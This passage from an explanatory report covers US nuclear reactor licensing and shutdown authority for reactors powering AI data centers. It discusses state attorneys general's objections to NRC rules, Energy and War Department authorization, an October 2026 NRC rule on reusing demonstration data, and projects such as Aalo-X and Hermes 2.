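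The attorneys general of nine states and the District of Columbia objected in *Comments of Attorneys General of New Mexico, California, Delaware, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts* (2026). They support nuclear power and accept that new technologies need new licensing rules, but they call many of the designs "largely untested and experimental" and say the NRC is leaving too much to the companies it regulates. An applicant could choose its own design standards and quality assurance program, and could redefine some regulatory terms if it justified doing so.

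The state attorneys general say this would leave the public with few fixed standards for judging whether a reactor was safe enough. They also object that later applicants could rely on the NRC's approval of a design, making it harder for a state to challenge the design at a new site. They argue that the NRC should slow down if it doesn't yet know enough to write specific safety criteria for each type of reactor and fuel.

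The NRC sets some fixed standards, including the two entry limits and the requirement for an immediate shutdown control, and it would review the final design before issuing a license. But whether a design meets the 1-rem limit depends partly on calculations, and a company using a new fuel or coolant has less operating experience to check them against. The states are right that this deserves caution, especially for the first few reactors.

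Research reactors don't fully answer their objection either. These reactors provide good evidence that small reactors can operate safely near many people, but because they normally have operators on site when running, they provide much less evidence about a commercial reactor that runs for months with nobody there. The NRC could deal with this by requiring a crew on site until the first reactor of each design has run reliably for some time.

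### Reactors authorized by the Energy or War Department

The Atomic Energy Act doesn't require an NRC license for a reactor that a contractor runs on behalf of the Energy Department. It has a similar exception for reactors the military acquires for its own purposes. The NRC normally can't order these reactors to shut down because it doesn't regulate them.

At a reactor authorized by the Energy Department, the Energy Secretary can issue a compliance order under the department's nuclear safety regulations. The order can require the company to stop work if it has violated a nuclear safety requirement or might do so. The company can ask the Secretary to withdraw the order, but must obey it in the meantime unless the Secretary suspends it. The operators would still have to shut the reactor down, as they would after an NRC order.

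The Secretary may also have power through contracts. Many federal contracts let the government end the work for its own convenience, and the department often owns the land. If an agreement had such terms, the Secretary could perhaps stop a reactor because of what an AI system was doing, without showing that the reactor was unsafe. The NRC has no comparable power. But the Secretary would have to be willing to stop the reactor, and the department is trying to get more reactors and data centers built.

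The Army issues permits for its own reactors and can withdraw them. Commanders can also order military operators to stop, while civilian operators would normally get that order through their employer. The military's main small-reactor projects are meant to supply bases. One of them, Project Pele, is a transportable reactor that would run at the Idaho National Laboratory. The Energy Department is responsible for authorizing it because the laboratory is one of the department's sites.

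At least some reactors under the Energy Department's authority are meant for data centers. Executive Order 14299 directed the department to authorize privately funded reactors at its sites to power AI infrastructure, among other uses. The order set a goal of having the first one running within 30 months, by November 2027.

The 1974 act that created the NRC generally requires an NRC license for a demonstration reactor if it operates as part of a utility's power system, or if its purpose is to show that a design is suitable for commercial use. A company that wanted to sell electricity to Amazon for 20 years would therefore have trouble relying on an Energy Department authorization alone. Relying on one would be easier to defend for a reactor that supplies a government AI project on government land.

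### What the October 2026 rule does

A developer might test a reactor under the Energy or War Department's authority and later want to sell the same design commercially. On October 22, 2026, the NRC finalized a rule that allows applicants to use data from those demonstrations, according to Patel's *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (2026). The rule takes effect 30 days after publication in the Federal Register.

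The rule lets a company use the earlier authorization to show that its design can perform its safety functions. In its explanation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the design must have been tested and shown to be able to function safely. The company must identify how the authorization satisfies each relevant NRC requirement and account for any differences in design, site, hazards or safety assumptions.

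For example, a company might test a 10 MW reactor in the Idaho desert with a crew on site, then want to put the same reactor beside a data center near a city and run it remotely. It could reuse the results on how the fuel and cooling behaved, but it would still have to show that the new site and the remote control system met the NRC's rules.

This rule doesn't turn the earlier authorization into an NRC license or change who may work the controls. Once the NRC licenses the commercial reactor, it can order the reactor to shut down, as it can any other plant it licenses. The main risk is that reviewers might look less closely at an old safety problem because another department had already accepted the design. Executive Order 14300 encourages this by telling the NRC to concentrate on new risks and not revisit those the other departments have addressed.

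### New reactors tied to data centers

The developer Aalo Atomics has planned the most direct connection between a new reactor and a data center, with an experimental data center next to its Aalo-X test reactor. It broke ground on the 10 MW reactor in August 2025 at the Idaho National Laboratory, under an Energy Department program for new designs. At full power, Aalo-X would produce about half a percent of the power that Amazon's Susquehanna contract will cover, so it is more useful as a test of the arrangement than as a source of power for AI.

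Google's first project, Hermes 2, is larger, and the NRC regulates it. In November 2024, the NRC issued construction permits for the plant, which Kairos Power plans to build in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Tennessee Valley Authority agreed in August 2025 to buy up to 50 MW from it, starting around 2030, to help supply the region where Google has data centers. The electricity will go to the public grid, so a shutdown at Hermes 2 shouldn't turn off Google's computers.

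Amazon is backing a plant in Washington State that would use X-energy reactors. The first four would together produce 320 MW, with operation planned for the 2030s. X-energy's design is a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, which uses helium as its coolant. In 2026, the NRC issued its first construction permit for this type of reactor in nearly 60 years (NRC, 2026). A construction permit lets the owner build the reactor, but the owner still needs an operating license to run it.
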